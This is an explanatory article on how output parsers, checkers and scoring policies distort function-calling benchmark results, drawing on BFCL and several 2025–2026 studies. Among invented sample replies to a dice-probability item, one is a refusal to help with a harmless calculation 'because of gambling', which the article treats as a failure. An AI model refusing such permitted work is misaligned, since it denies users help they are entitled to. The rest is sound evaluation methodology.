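# How output parsers distort the evaluation of chat models on function calling

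## From a chat reply to an executable function call

Function calling, or tool use, lets a chat model request work from other software. A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages. It produces only text, so on its own it cannot look up today's weather or search a company's database. A program connected to the model can do both if the model names the function to run and supplies the inputs in a form the program can execute. Such a request is a function call, or tool call.

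Benchmarks of function calling give a model hundreds or thousands of tasks and count how often it makes the right call. A chat reply is a string of text, so a program called a parser has to find the call in it before the call can be compared with the expected one. The parser may overlook a call that is there or report one that the model never made. Either mistake affects the model's score, and nobody can tell from the score alone that the parser caused it.

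### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

The usual benchmark is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), an open-source project of the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe a test of single and parallel calls in several programming languages, of abstention (making no call when no tool fits) and of longer tasks that take many steps. According to the software package's page, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, version 1 had only single-turn calls, version 2 added material contributed by companies and open-source users, version 3 added conversations of several turns, and version 4 added web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to format. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source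 LLMs*, ran sixteen models on a version 3 set of 4,423 items, 1,122 of which test whether a model refrains from calling.

Other researchers build on BFCL, which the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a widely used reference point. In *Live API-Bench*, a benchmark whose functions query real databases, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) used BFCL's prompt format for one of their three datasets and sorted their models' errors into BFCL's categories. These prompts and categories already exist, and using them makes results easier to compare. BFCL's method of comparing calls is also deterministic, so the same call always gets the same verdict, and no second language model has to act as judge. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of different notations for tools and calls, gives this as a reason to regard BFCL as the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it uses. But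 studies that reuse BFCL's prompts may parse the replies differently. Elder and colleagues used parsers specific to each model.

### What the model knows about a tool

Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, the documentation of a small port of the benchmark, shows one item in full. A user has been playing a game in which a die lands on six 60% of the time, and asks for the probability of rolling exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The question comes with a list of tools, which here contains only the function `calc_binomial_probability`. A one-line description says that the function calculates the probability of getting k successes in n trials. Its three required parameters are `n`, the number of trials (an integer); `k`, the number of successes (an integer); and `p`, the probability of success (a float, which is a number that can have a decimal part).

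A standard function definition includes a name, a description and typed parameters. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes a function as a tool defined by a JSON schema. JSON is a common text format for structured data, and a schema states which fields the data must have and of what type. Anthropic's *Define tools* likewise has developers supply a name and a detailed description in plain text. The model is not given the function's code, so it has to rely on this description.

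The model then has to translate the question into arguments. "20 times" becomes `n=20`, "exactly five" becomes `k=5`, and 60% becomes `p=0.6`. A model that writes `p=60` gets the call wrong even though it matched the right value to the right parameter. The expected call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`.

In ordinary use, the call comes in the middle of a longer exchange. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes such an exchange for a weather lookup. The model's response includes a block with the call, the developer's code runs the lookup, and a second request sends the result back so that the model can answer the user. For the dice question, the function would return about 0.00129, and the user would read something like "about 0.13%". A single-turn benchmark item ends with the call, so it tests only the first half of this exchange.

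### Prompt mode and native mode

An evaluator can hand the tool list to the model in two ways.

In prompt mode, the prompt contains the tool list as text and instructions for writing a call. The reply is also text, and the benchmark's own parser extracts the call from it. Elder and colleagues print the BFCL-style prompt they gave to Meta's Llama models. It prescribes the form `[func_name1(params_name1=params_value1, ...)]` and includes the sentence "You SHOULD NOT include any other text in the response." It also contains an instruction to point out when no function fits or when the question lacks a required parameter, which is hard to do without other text.

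In native mode, the evaluator sends the tool list in a separate field of the request and receives the call, already parsed, in a separate field of the response. Sassella and colleagues explain that the inference server, the software that runs the model, handles the conversion in both directions. The model still generates a string, and a parser on the server still has to recognise a call in it, but the evaluator has less control over how it does so. When Sassella and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 nano through Microsoft's Azure cloud, they could not control the parsing, which happened on the server.

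BFCL lists the two modes as separate entries and adds "-FC" to the model's name for native ones, so each leaderboard row gives a model's score in one mode. Published tables can mix the two. Sassella and colleagues, for example, tried both modes where a model supported both, generally reported the better result, and marked each row with the mode used.

The choice between native and prompt mode can change scores considerably. *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark built on real-world tools, compares the two modes on the same models. In its more constrained setting, with a small number of tools, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.28 in native mode and 35.55 in prompt mode. *MCPVerse* attributes this drop to a mismatch between the call templates in the prompt and those in the model's training. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored higher in prompt mode, with 49.66 against 44.82 in native mode. Neither gap can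 be attributed to the parser alone, because switching modes changes both the parser and what the model sees, which affects what it writes. Isolating the parser's effect requires applying different parsers to the same replies.

### From reply to score

Suppose the model runs in prompt mode and answers the dice question with only the expected call, in the prescribed brackets. Two programs then handle the reply.

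First, the parser turns the string into zero or more function calls. Here it produces a single call to `calc_binomial_probability` with three arguments and their values. (The next section explains how.) The parser has no access to the right answer, so if the model had written `p=0.4`, the parser would have passed that along too.

The checker then compares the parsed call with the expected one. For most single-turn items, BFCL's checker works on an abstract syntax tree, which represents code by its structure instead of its characters. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses BFCL to test its own models, explains that this makes the check ignore argument order and formatting but remain strict about types. A call with `k=5` written before `n=20` therefore passes, while one with `n="20"` fails because it gives text where the function needs an integer. The dice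 item comes from a category called "exec_simple", and its record also specifies an exact match for the result of executing the call, so a checker can run the function and compare the numbers.

The score for the item is then one or zero, and the score for a category is the share of items that pass.

A zero from the checker means something different from a zero caused by the parser. If the checker rejects `p=60`, the model got the argument wrong. If the parser returns nothing, the checker has no call to compare, and the zero doesn't show whether the model understood the question. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) separates these steps in an audit of its own results. The audit first decodes the models' text into calls, then applies BFCL's checker to items that need a call and a different rule to items where no call is right. BFCL's software generates and evaluates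 replies with separate commands, and the first stores the replies in their own folder, so an evaluator who suspects the parser can read what the model wrote.

### Seven replies to the dice question

Models do not always reply with just a call in the requested format. The table shows seven invented replies to the dice question. The prompt prescribes the bracketed form and forbids other text. The parser is strict, meaning it accepts only the prescribed format. *Notation Matters* built a strict parser into BFCL's prompt mode, and this parser treats the model's entire response as the call.

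| Kind of reply | Specimen | Usable call in the reply? | What a strict parser reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean call | `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]` | Yes | The call |
| Call after reasoning | "Each roll is an independent trial with two outcomes, six or not six …" and so on for a page, then `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]` | Yes | Nothing |
| Call in the wrong format | `[{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}]` | Yes | Nothing |
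| Direct answer | "The chance of exactly five sixes is about 0.13%." | No | Nothing |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean exactly five sixes, or at least five?" | No | Nothing |
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with gambling." | No | Nothing |
| Reply cut off by the length limit | "To find the odds, first count the ways of choosing five rolls out of twenty, which" | No | Nothing |

The first reply scores one and the other six score zero. If the evaluator records only the parsed calls, these six unparsed replies can all appear as an empty list, even though they have little in common.

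The second and third replies contain the right function with the right arguments, but the parser does not find the call. This is a missed call. The model did disobey the prompt, and an application that expects bare brackets and parses just as strictly would also fail on these replies. Elder and colleagues take roughly this view of replies that depart from the required format, which they say "reflect genuine deployment failures". But whoever writes the prompt chooses the format. The third reply, marked wrong here, has exactly the form that Elder and colleagues prescribed to OpenAI's GPT-4o in the same set of experiments in which they prescribed brackets to Llama. A zero for that reply shows that the model did not follow one notation, but very little about whether it can pick a function and fill in its arguments, which is what most readers take a function-calling score to mean.

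The other four replies contain no call, so the parser is right to find none. The direct answer is correct, since the probability of exactly five sixes is 15,504 × 0.6⁵ × 0.4¹⁵, or about 0.00129, but it fails because the item requires the model to call the function. In a real case reported by Sassella and colleagues, GPT-5 nano in native mode solved a quadratic equation from BFCL by hand, gave both roots correctly and got no credit.

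The clarifying question fails for a better reason, since the user has already said "exactly five". If the item had left out the number of rolls, a question would be the right reply, and BFCL has separate rules for items where no call is right. The refusal is a failure to help with a harmless calculation. In the truncated reply, the model may well have been working towards the right call when it reached the limit, which the evaluator may have chosen.

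A more tolerant parser, one that tries several formats or searches for a call inside other text, could recover both missed calls. But it could also report a false call, one that the model did not make. Suppose the refusal had instead read, "I'm sorry, but I can't run `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)` for a gambling question." A parser that searches for anything shaped like a call would extract this one, which matches the expected call, and the checker would give the refusal full marks.

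## How a parser finds a call in text

Parsers differ mainly in how much other text they allow around a call and how many notations they accept. The kinds of calls a parser tends to miss, and the kinds of text it tends to mistake for calls, therefore depend on its extraction method.

### Decoding the whole reply

The strictest method passes the entire reply to a standard JSON decoder. Suppose the model answers the dice question with `{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}` and nothing else. The decoder returns a data structure, and the parser takes the function's name and arguments from it. If the reply also contains "Sure!", a code fence or reasoning, decoding fails and the parser returns no call. This method therefore often misses calls, but it rarely reports a false one, because a reply that contains only a complete, well-formed call is unlikely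 to be anything else.

JSON is just as strict inside the call. It doesn't allow arithmetic, for instance, so if a model writes `"p": 60/100`, the decoder rejects it even though the value is right.

BFCL's prompt mode uses Python notation instead. The prescribed form, `[calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)]`, is a legal Python expression, so Python's parser can turn it into a syntax tree. The top of the tree is a list with one element, a call, which contains a function name and three named arguments with their values. BFCL's code walks the tree to collect the name and arguments. For Java and JavaScript items, the code removes the outer brackets and passes the rest to a parser for that language. Llama Stack, Meta's open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a copy of this code.

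The parser is lenient about how argument values are written. It evaluates arithmetic, so `p=60/100` reaches the checker as 0.6. It also reads a bare word as a string, so `city=Miami` becomes "Miami", although Python would raise an error if it ran that call as written.

The rule for bare words can also count against a model. Truth values are `True` and `False` in Python but lower case in JSON. If a model puts `true` into a bracketed call, Python treats it as another bare word. The parser returns the text "true", and a checker that expects a truth value rejects it. The evaluator's log then shows a wrong argument type, although the model's mistake was using JSON's spelling instead of Python's.

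Like JSON decoding, this method fails completely when there is text around the call, because a sentence about independent trials is not a Python expression. It also fails when the call is in the wrong format. The JSON list in the previous section's table is legal Python, but it contains a dictionary where the parser needs a call. The parser finds a false call only when the reply looks like code. For example, if a model answers the dice question with `round(0.00129, 4)`, a parser that does not compare names with the tool list will report a call to a function named `round`.

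### Searching inside the reply

More tolerant parsers search for the call within a longer text. The search is easiest if the prompt tells the model to mark the call. *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (Emanuilov, 2025) describes Bulgarian models trained to put each call in a code fence labelled `tool_call`, as a JSON object with a name and arguments. Other systems use a pair of tags. A regular expression (a text search pattern) finds the markers, and a JSON decoder reads the text between them. The parser can then extract the call even if the model reasons before it or comments after it.

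With this method, most missed calls come from problems with the markers. The model may label the fence `json`, omit the closing tag or reach the length limit before writing it. In Emanuilov's template, the closing fence follows the JSON object on the same line, so a pattern that requires it on its own line would miss the call even in a reply that copied the template exactly. False calls come from marked text that is not a request, such as an example in a fence or a draft that the model went on to reject.

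If there are no markers, a parser can look for braces. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) used a parser that removes any code fences, takes everything from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, and decodes it as JSON. They tested five open models with fewer than two billion parameters on 100 prompts. Each prompt named the tool, listed every argument with its value, and asked for only a JSON object. Each model answered every prompt twice, once with greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) and once with random sampling, for a total of 1,000 replies.

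Shahriar and Mastoi then re-scored the saved replies by decoding each one without removing or extracting anything. The replies stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the parser. The table gives the number of replies at each stage.

| Model and decoding | Replies | Strict JSON | Recovered JSON | Correct call after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, sampling | 100 | 5 | 83 | 79 |
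| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy | 100 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, greedy | 100 | 0 | 82 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, sampling | 100 | 0 | 54 | 32 |
| Phi-1.5, Pythia and TinyLlama, both settings | 600 | 0 | 18 | 10 |

Only 5 of the 1,000 replies are valid JSON as written, but the recovery parser finds a JSON object in 312. Under the strict parser, all five models do about equally badly. After recovery, Alibaba's Qwen models produce a correct call in 32% to 79% of replies, depending on size and decoding, and none of the other three models gets above 7%. Shahriar and Mastoi treat the recovery step as part of the system they are measuring and want evaluators to report both figures. That seems right, since a program that accepts only bare JSON would reject nearly all of these replies, while a few lines of code can recover a JSON object from almost a third of them.

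The extreme gap should not be generalized to current chat models, because the five models are small, some were not trained to follow instructions, and Shahriar and Mastoi did not use chat templates, the message layouts on which chat models are trained.

The recovery parser misses calls too. Shahriar and Mastoi attribute 588 of 658 failures to JSON recovery, though their results by condition add up to 688 of 732. Either way, the share is roughly nine in ten. Some of these replies contain no call at all, and some are cut off at the 150-token limit. But others repeat the JSON object, so the text from the first brace to the last contains two objects, which a JSON decoder will not accept as one. Shahriar and Mastoi list this merging among their limitations.

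Shahriar and Mastoi's results by tool show how such failures can make a model seem unable to handle a type of request. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-1.5B got every calculation, email and to-do item right but all 20 weather items wrong. They read the saved replies and attributed all 20 failures to formatting that the parser could not recover, not to a general inability to copy the values. With sampling, the same model got 70% of the weather items right.

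This method can also produce false calls, since it ignores the text before and after the braces. A model that writes "I will not send this:" and then a complete JSON object gets credit for the call. The benchmark has no items where the right response is a refusal or a clarifying question, so its scores don't measure how often this would happen.

### Trying one format after another

A parser can also try several formats in turn until one yields a call. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) needed such a parser because it combines items from five older benchmarks that prescribe different notations. It measures how disturbances such as typing errors and tool timeouts affect 21 models, not whether they follow a notation, so it uses a tolerant parser with strict scoring.

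The parser takes in the reply together with the name of the benchmark that the item came from, which determines the order of the attempts. It then returns the calls from the first format that matches. The list includes:

- BFCL's brackets, also with a colon in place of the equals sign, as in `[func(a:1)]`;
- JSON between tags, in several spellings of the tag;
- a line beginning `Action:` followed by one beginning `Action Input:`;
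- a function name followed by a colon and a JSON object;
- a form that resembles the end of a web address, `fn?p1=v1&p2=v2`;
- a JSON object on its own;
- a bare Python call.

The parser also accepts aliases for field names in the JSON object. The function's name may be in a field called `name`, `function`, `tool`, `func_name`, `tool_name` or `action`, and the field with the arguments may have any of five names. Elder and colleagues' parser for Live API-Bench is the same kind of parser and has four stages.

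A list like this recovers many calls that a strict parser misses, including the JSON call in the previous section's table. It also produces false calls, for two main reasons. The search stops at the first match, so an accidental match in an early format hides a real call in a later one. The aliases also widen the search, so if a model answers in JSON with a field called `name` or `action`, the parser may treat the answer as a call.

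This second kind of error has very little effect on AgentRobustBench scores, because Zhou and colleagues kept only items that have a correct call, and a reply without a real call would have failed anyway. On abstention items, where the correct reply makes no call, the same parser could mark a correct reply as wrong. How tolerant an evaluator can make the parser therefore depends on the items as well as on the models.

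Several formats in the list are labeled with the name of the model that made them necessary. The colon version was added for a small Qwen model trained for tool use, and the web-address form for Meta's Llama 3.2. Zhou and colleagues saved the models' replies and parsed them again whenever they extended the parser, so they didn't have to rerun the models. But a parser extended this way is fitted to the models its developers have looked at. It will miss calls from a new model with its own notation until somebody reads that model's replies and adds the format.

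The same difficulty affects the error categories. Zhou and colleagues sort failed replies into four groups:

- an empty tool call is a reply with no text;
- an omitted tool call is a reply with text in which every format on the list failed;
- a wrong tool call has a parsed call with the wrong name or arguments;
- a small remainder covers rules specific to one benchmark.

A response counts as "omitted" if the parser returns an empty list, regardless of what the model did. The category includes refusals, requests for more information, and valid calls in a notation the parser doesn't list.

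This matters for one of the study's findings. When a tool's first response was an error, a three-billion-parameter model failed to recover in 808 cases, and 47.0% of those failures counted as omitted calls. A version trained on deliberately disturbed examples failed in 702 cases, of which 34.2% counted as omitted calls. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more persistent in retrying. They may well be right, since in one case they print, the model without this training responds to a timeout by asking the user for an access token it already has. Both versions also share a training recipe and a reward for correct format, so a change of notation is not the most likely explanation. But a model whose calls were simply easier for the parser to read would produce the same shift, and only counting the unreadable calls among the omitted ones could rule that out.

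A benchmark can prescribe several formats and compare the scores, instead of accepting many formats. BFCL does this in the format-sensitivity test of version 4, which its maintainer, Berkeley's Gorilla project, announced on 17 July 2025. BFCL reports the result separately and does not count it in the overall score. Each format needs its own prompt, so the model must generate new responses for each one, and a drop in the score cannot be attributed to the parser alone.

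### One reply, four parsers

The methods can disagree completely about a single reply. In this invented answer to the dice question, the model drafts a call, rejects it, writes another and then closes a parenthesis with a brace by mistake:

````
My first idea was [calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=6, p=0.6)],
but the user wants five sixes, not six.

```json
{"name": "calc_binomial_probability", "arguments": {"n": 20, "k": 5, "p": 0.6}}
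```

(The other fifteen rolls show something else.}
````

A person can immediately see which call is the model's final one, but a parser that decodes the whole reply as JSON or Python finds no call. The table shows what four more tolerant parsers return and how a checker that expects exactly one call would then score the item.

| Parser | What it returns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| From the first brace to the last | No call | Fail: no call |
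| List of formats, brackets before JSON | The draft, with `k=6` | Fail: wrong value |
| Search for a fenced block | The final call, with `k=5` | Pass |
| Search that collects every match in every format | Both calls | Fail: wrong number of calls |

The first parser fails only because of the stray brace. Without it, the text between the outermost braces would be the final call. The parser that tries a list of formats matches the brackets first and stops, so it reports a call that the model had already rejected. The parser that collects every call finds the right one, but the extra call makes the item count as wrong.

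An evaluator who read only the error labels would wrongly conclude that the model has three separate problems, namely that it fails to call tools, miscounts, and makes superfluous calls. Searching for a fenced block can also return the wrong call, as it would have here if the model had fenced the draft and put the final call in brackets.

### When the software repairs the call

The parsers described so far only select text, but some systems also change the text they select. *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2026) describes an entry to an Arabic function-calling competition. The entry uses a fine-tuned version of the Arabic-English model ALLaM-7B, which writes brief reasoning and then a JSON object that contains either a call or the word "none".

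Their software takes the first valid JSON object after the reasoning and edits it. If the model chose a function that was not among the candidates, the software replaces the call with "none". It deletes arguments that are not in the function's definition, empty values, and values outside a permitted list. Finally, it replaces the model's reasoning with a fixed Arabic sentence that fits the chosen function.

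This kind of repair can make wrong answers pass. Suppose a model added an invented argument, `sides=6`, to the dice call. A checker that requires an exact match would reject the call, but would accept it if the software had deleted the extra argument first. Likewise, if the software deleted a call to a non-existent tool on an abstention item, the model would get credit for abstaining.

The edits to the calls made almost no difference. Khairallah and Zubiaga compared the raw and repaired output on 545 development items, and only one item changed. The model had called a function outside the candidate set, and the software changed the call to "none", which was the expected answer. Function accuracy rose from 0.9963 to 0.9982, while the share of calls with exactly correct arguments stayed at 0.8920.

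The replacement of the reasoning matters more. One of the competition's scores is a weighted sum:

B = 0.3 × function accuracy + 0.5 × exact arguments + 0.2 × ThinkRate

ThinkRate is the share of outputs that contain some reasoning. Since the software always inserts a sentence, ThinkRate is always 1, and the system receives the full 0.2 whatever the model wrote. On the development items its B score was 0.9454, so more than a fifth of the score was guaranteed. The model was trained to write the reasoning, so it might have earned that credit anyway, but readers can't tell from the score whether it did. Khairallah and Zubiaga acknowledge that their scores measure "trace presence, not faithfulness".

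The repairs were acceptable in the competition because it ranked whole systems, and an application that refuses to run a non-existent function is better than one that tries. But the resulting score doesn't measure the model by itself.

### What BFCL checks after parsing

In the copy of BFCL's code in Llama Stack, the checker for a simple item first requires exactly one call, then checks the function's name and arguments. Required arguments must be present, but the checker is lenient about missing optional ones, as Zhou and colleagues, who adopted the rule, note. Each value must have the right type, except that an integer is accepted where a float is expected, and must match one on a list of acceptable answers. For items with several parallel calls, the checker looks for a match for each expected call in any order.

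When the developers added the benchmark to Llama Stack, they wrote that this comparison ensures the two calls are "syntactically and semantically equivalent". The claim of semantic equivalence is too strong, because the checker accepts only the values on its list, and a correct value can be missing from it.

Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) encountered this problem in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* when they reworded BFCL's questions. One question asks for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the checker accepts "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL" as the location, even though "FL" does not identify the city. After the rewording changed the city to "Miami,FL", models wrote "Miami, FL" and failed because that form is not among the accepted answers.

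Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor tested nine models on 200 items, and scores were 8% to 19% lower with the reworded questions than with the originals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.915 to 0.845, and IBM's Granite 3.1 8B from 0.945 to 0.770. Between 70% and 90% of the errors were mismatched argument values. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the evaluation method, not to the models' sensitivity to wording.

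The conclusion is plausible, but the figures do not quite establish it. A mismatched value may be a correct answer in other words or a wrong answer, and the study does not report how many there were of each. The best support is a manual check of 50 reworded questions, which found no changes in meaning. "Miami, FL" also might not work in every real weather service.

The parser extracted "Miami, FL" exactly as the model wrote it, so a more tolerant parser would not help. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest comparing values by meaning instead of by exact match, which would mark the Miami answer correct. But if a language model made the comparison, BFCL would lose the fixed verdicts that make its results easy to reproduce.

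In a second experiment in the same study, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original questions but added about three related tools to each item, then sorted the resulting failures by type. Wrong syntax, the category closest to a parsing failure, accounted for none of the failures in six of the nine models, 9% in Granite, 26% in OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 33% in its o1-mini. These percentages are based on few replies, since the o1-mini score fell only from 0.905 to 0.885 on 200 items. But they suggest that syntax failures occur mainly in particular models, so an average over all nine would hide them.

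## How unparsed replies are counted, and how far scores and rankings move

When a parser finds no call in a reply, the evaluator still has to decide how that reply affects the score. Four policies are common, and switching from one to another can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Four policies and what they estimate

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 items that require a function call. The parser finds 600 correct calls and 300 wrong ones in Model A's replies, and cannot parse the other 100. For Model B, it finds 560 correct calls and 140 wrong ones, and cannot parse the other 300. In the table, c is the number of correct calls the parser finds, u the number of unparsed replies, N the number of items, and r the number of correct calls a second parser recovers.

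| Policy | Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | c / N | 60% | 56% |
| Drop | c / (N − u) | 66.7% | 80% |
| Retry once | Depends on the new replies | 66% if retries go like first attempts | 72.8% if retries go like first attempts |
| Read with a second parser | (c + r) / N | 60% to 70% | 56% to 86% |

When unparsed replies are counted as wrong, the score estimates how often the model and this parser together deliver a correct call. That is the right figure for a developer who will use the same prompt and parser. However, it underestimates how often the model chose the right function and arguments if any unparsed reply contains a correct call.

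Dropping unparsed replies gives the accuracy among replies that the parser could read. This equals the model's accuracy on the whole benchmark only if the unparsed replies are correct as often as the parsed ones. For model B, that means assuming 240 correct calls that were never checked. The two models are also scored on different items, 900 for A and 700 for B. If a model's replies tend to ramble or run out of space on hard items, dropping them removes those items from its test.

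Scoring with a retry estimates the accuracy of an application that asks again whenever parsing fails. If second attempts succeed as often as first ones, a single retry adds 60 correct calls for A and 168 for B, which puts B ahead. An application that retries would see this gain, but B needs 1,300 requests instead of 1,000. Retrying does little under greedy decoding, since the model will usually write the same reply again.

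A second parser, such as a more tolerant program or another language model, estimates what a perfect parser would report. It also misses some calls and reports false ones, so its output needs checking too.

### How much the unparsed replies could change

The evaluator can calculate how far the score could move without reading any of the unparsed replies. Let h be the number of them that contain a correct call. A perfect parser would find exactly those calls, so it would report an accuracy of (c + h) / N. Since h can't be less than 0 or more than u, this gives

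c / N ≤ accuracy with a perfect parser ≤ (c + u) / N.

The gap between the bounds is u / N, the share of unparsed replies. Model A's score ranges from 60% to 70%, and model B's from 56% to 86%. B could therefore be anywhere from 14 points behind A to 26 points ahead.

Which model is better depends on how many of the unparsed replies are correct. If the same share is correct for both models, B leads once that share exceeds 20%. If all of A's unparsed replies are correct, B needs about 47% of its own to be correct to lead. Reading a modest sample of B's 300 unparsed replies would probably show which model is better.

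The score after dropping always lies between the bounds because it assumes one particular value of h, but the counts don't support that value over any other. The upper bound is generous because it treats every refusal and reply cut off mid-sentence as a correct call.

The calculation assumes that the parser makes no mistakes on the replies it parses. If some of the c correct calls are false calls, the true figure may be below the lower bound. If the parser picked up a rejected draft instead of the final call, a reply marked wrong may be right, and the true figure may be above the upper bound. The bounds apply only to items that require a call, because an unparsed reply often counts as correct on items where the right response is to make no call.

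### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The most detailed evidence on how much these choices matter comes from question answering. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions, using ten models. They describe the score of a model m on a benchmark as the result of five nested steps:

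S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

D is the dataset, P turns its questions into prompts, I runs the model on them, E extracts and scores the answers, and A combines the scores into one number. A parser is part of E, but its input depends on P and I.

Berriche and colleagues found 15 recurring kinds of failure, with at least two in every benchmark. They also compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code on nine settings, making 72 comparisons. In 36 of them, the documentation didn't define the setting. In eight more, the documentation conflicted with the code or the released materials conflicted with each other. Anyone who reruns these benchmarks therefore has to choose many of the settings themselves.

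The table shows some of the largest effects. The last column indicates whether both scores come from the same stored replies.

| Benchmark and model | Change | Score before | Score after | Same replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | No stop at the first newline, and room to finish reasoning | 0.0% | 85.9% | No |
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Output limit raised from 5 to 16 tokens | 0.3% | 81.4% | No |
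| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | Random sampling instead of greedy decoding | 17.2% | 57.2% | No |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Answer only has to match the start of the reply | 0.3% | 80.0% | Yes |
| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | Unparsed replies counted as wrong, not dropped | 100.0% | 0.2% | Yes |
| SECURE, Primus-Nemotron | Unparsed replies counted as wrong, not dropped | 100.0% | 9.4% | Yes |

#### When there is no answer to extract

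RedSage-Bench stops generation at the first newline, which is reasonable for a model that answers with a single letter. But Alibaba's Qwen3.6 reasons first and outputs a newline before any part of the answer, so the evaluator receives an empty string. This setting lowered the model's score by 85.9 points, which no parser could have recovered.

SecEval limits replies to five tokens, but the Azure service that ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluator stored the error messages as if they were replies, and the extractor searched them for the letters A to D. The letters it found by accident were the multiple-choice equivalent of false calls, and some were correct, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%.

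In CyberMetric, the prompt caused the unparsed replies. It ends by asking for the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Google's Gemma-4 copied the placeholder in 404 of 500 replies, and the security model Foundation-Sec returned nothing in 490. Berriche and colleagues found no recoverable answer in any reply the extractor had rejected. When they removed the placeholder, all four affected models gave valid answers.

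#### Different extractors on the same replies

RedSage-Bench's software calculates three scores from each set of replies and does not specify which is official. One of them, exact match, accepts only replies that consist of the answer alone, while another, prefix match, accepts any reply that begins with the answer. Primus-Merged, another security model, often gives the right letter and then continues in prose, so it scores 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match.

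Six of the ten models change by less than two points between these rules, while the other four gain between 24.5 and 79.7. The median change of 1.3 points is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular model changes. The top-ranked model also depends on the rule. GPT-5.4 leads Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 90.7% to 90.5% under exact match, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by 91.3% to 90.7% under prefix match.

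Other extractors differ in which part of a reply they search. One CTI-Bench task asks for a CVSS vector, a coded string that describes the severity of a software vulnerability. Berriche and colleagues applied two extractors to the same replies, one that reads only the last line and one that takes the last vector anywhere in the text. Their results differed for 30.4% of the 7,142 replies in which at least one extractor found a vector. They differed for 96.5% of Primus-Merged's replies and none of GPT-5.4's. In one reply, Primus-Merged gives the correct vector and then goes on to write about a course unit, so the last line contains no answer.

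AthenaBench also scores only the last line of each reply in its task of identifying attack techniques. A model that names the right techniques in its reasoning but leaves them out of that line gets no credit. A single model's scores on this task differed by up to 40 points across three prompt styles, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The median difference was 7 points. The models wrote new replies for each prompt, so the last-line rule may account for only part of the difference.

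#### Two readable replies in a thousand

Another CTI-Bench task asks models to match a vulnerability to an entry in CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Gemma-4 answered 1,000 of these questions, and the extractor found a CWE identifier in two of its replies, both correct. CTI-Bench's scoring drops unparsed replies, so Gemma-4 received 100.0%, the highest score of the ten models. Its score over all 1,000 questions is 0.2%.

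The bounds for this result, 0.2% and 100%, are so far apart that they give almost no information. Of the 998 unparsed replies, however, 945 contain text, such as a repeated number, but no CWE identifier. The rest appear to be empty, so a perfect parser would also have given a score of 0.2%.

But Gemma-4 can do the task, and it scored 70.9% when Berriche and colleagues generated new replies with standardized prompts and settings. The 0.2% accurately measures the model's original replies and the 70.9% measures what it can write under better conditions, while the 100% measures neither.

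Less extreme cases can still reverse a ranking, as with models A and B. On CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, Meta's Llama-3.3 beats Foundation-Sec by 66.1% to 32.9% if the evaluator drops unparsed replies, but Foundation-Sec leads by 27.8% to 24.7% if unparsed replies count as wrong. These scores imply that about 63% of Llama-3.3's replies and 16% of Foundation-Sec's were unparsed. Depending on how many of those replies were correct, Llama-3.3's accuracy could be anywhere from roughly 25% to 87%, and Foundation-Sec's from roughly 28% to 43%.

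With new replies and standardized scoring, Llama-3.3 scored 65.6% and Foundation-Sec 56.4%. Foundation-Sec's new score is well above its upper bound. Either the new prompts and settings improved its answers, or the original extractor misread some of the replies it parsed, and the bounds don't account for either possibility.

#### How far the rankings moved

Berriche and colleagues then standardized the settings for all eight benchmarks as far as the tasks allowed. They counted unparsed replies as wrong and used GPT-5.4 both to extract and to grade the answers. They instructed it to extract what the model said, without correcting or inferring anything. In one reply, Llama-3.3 named the right weakness early on but then went back and forth between others without settling on one, and GPT-5.4 recorded no answer.

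This second parser, GPT-5.4, seems reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently graded the other nine models' replies and agreed with it on 99.6% of verdicts. Human annotators checked 120 cases chosen as likely to be difficult and found GPT-5.4 right in 113.

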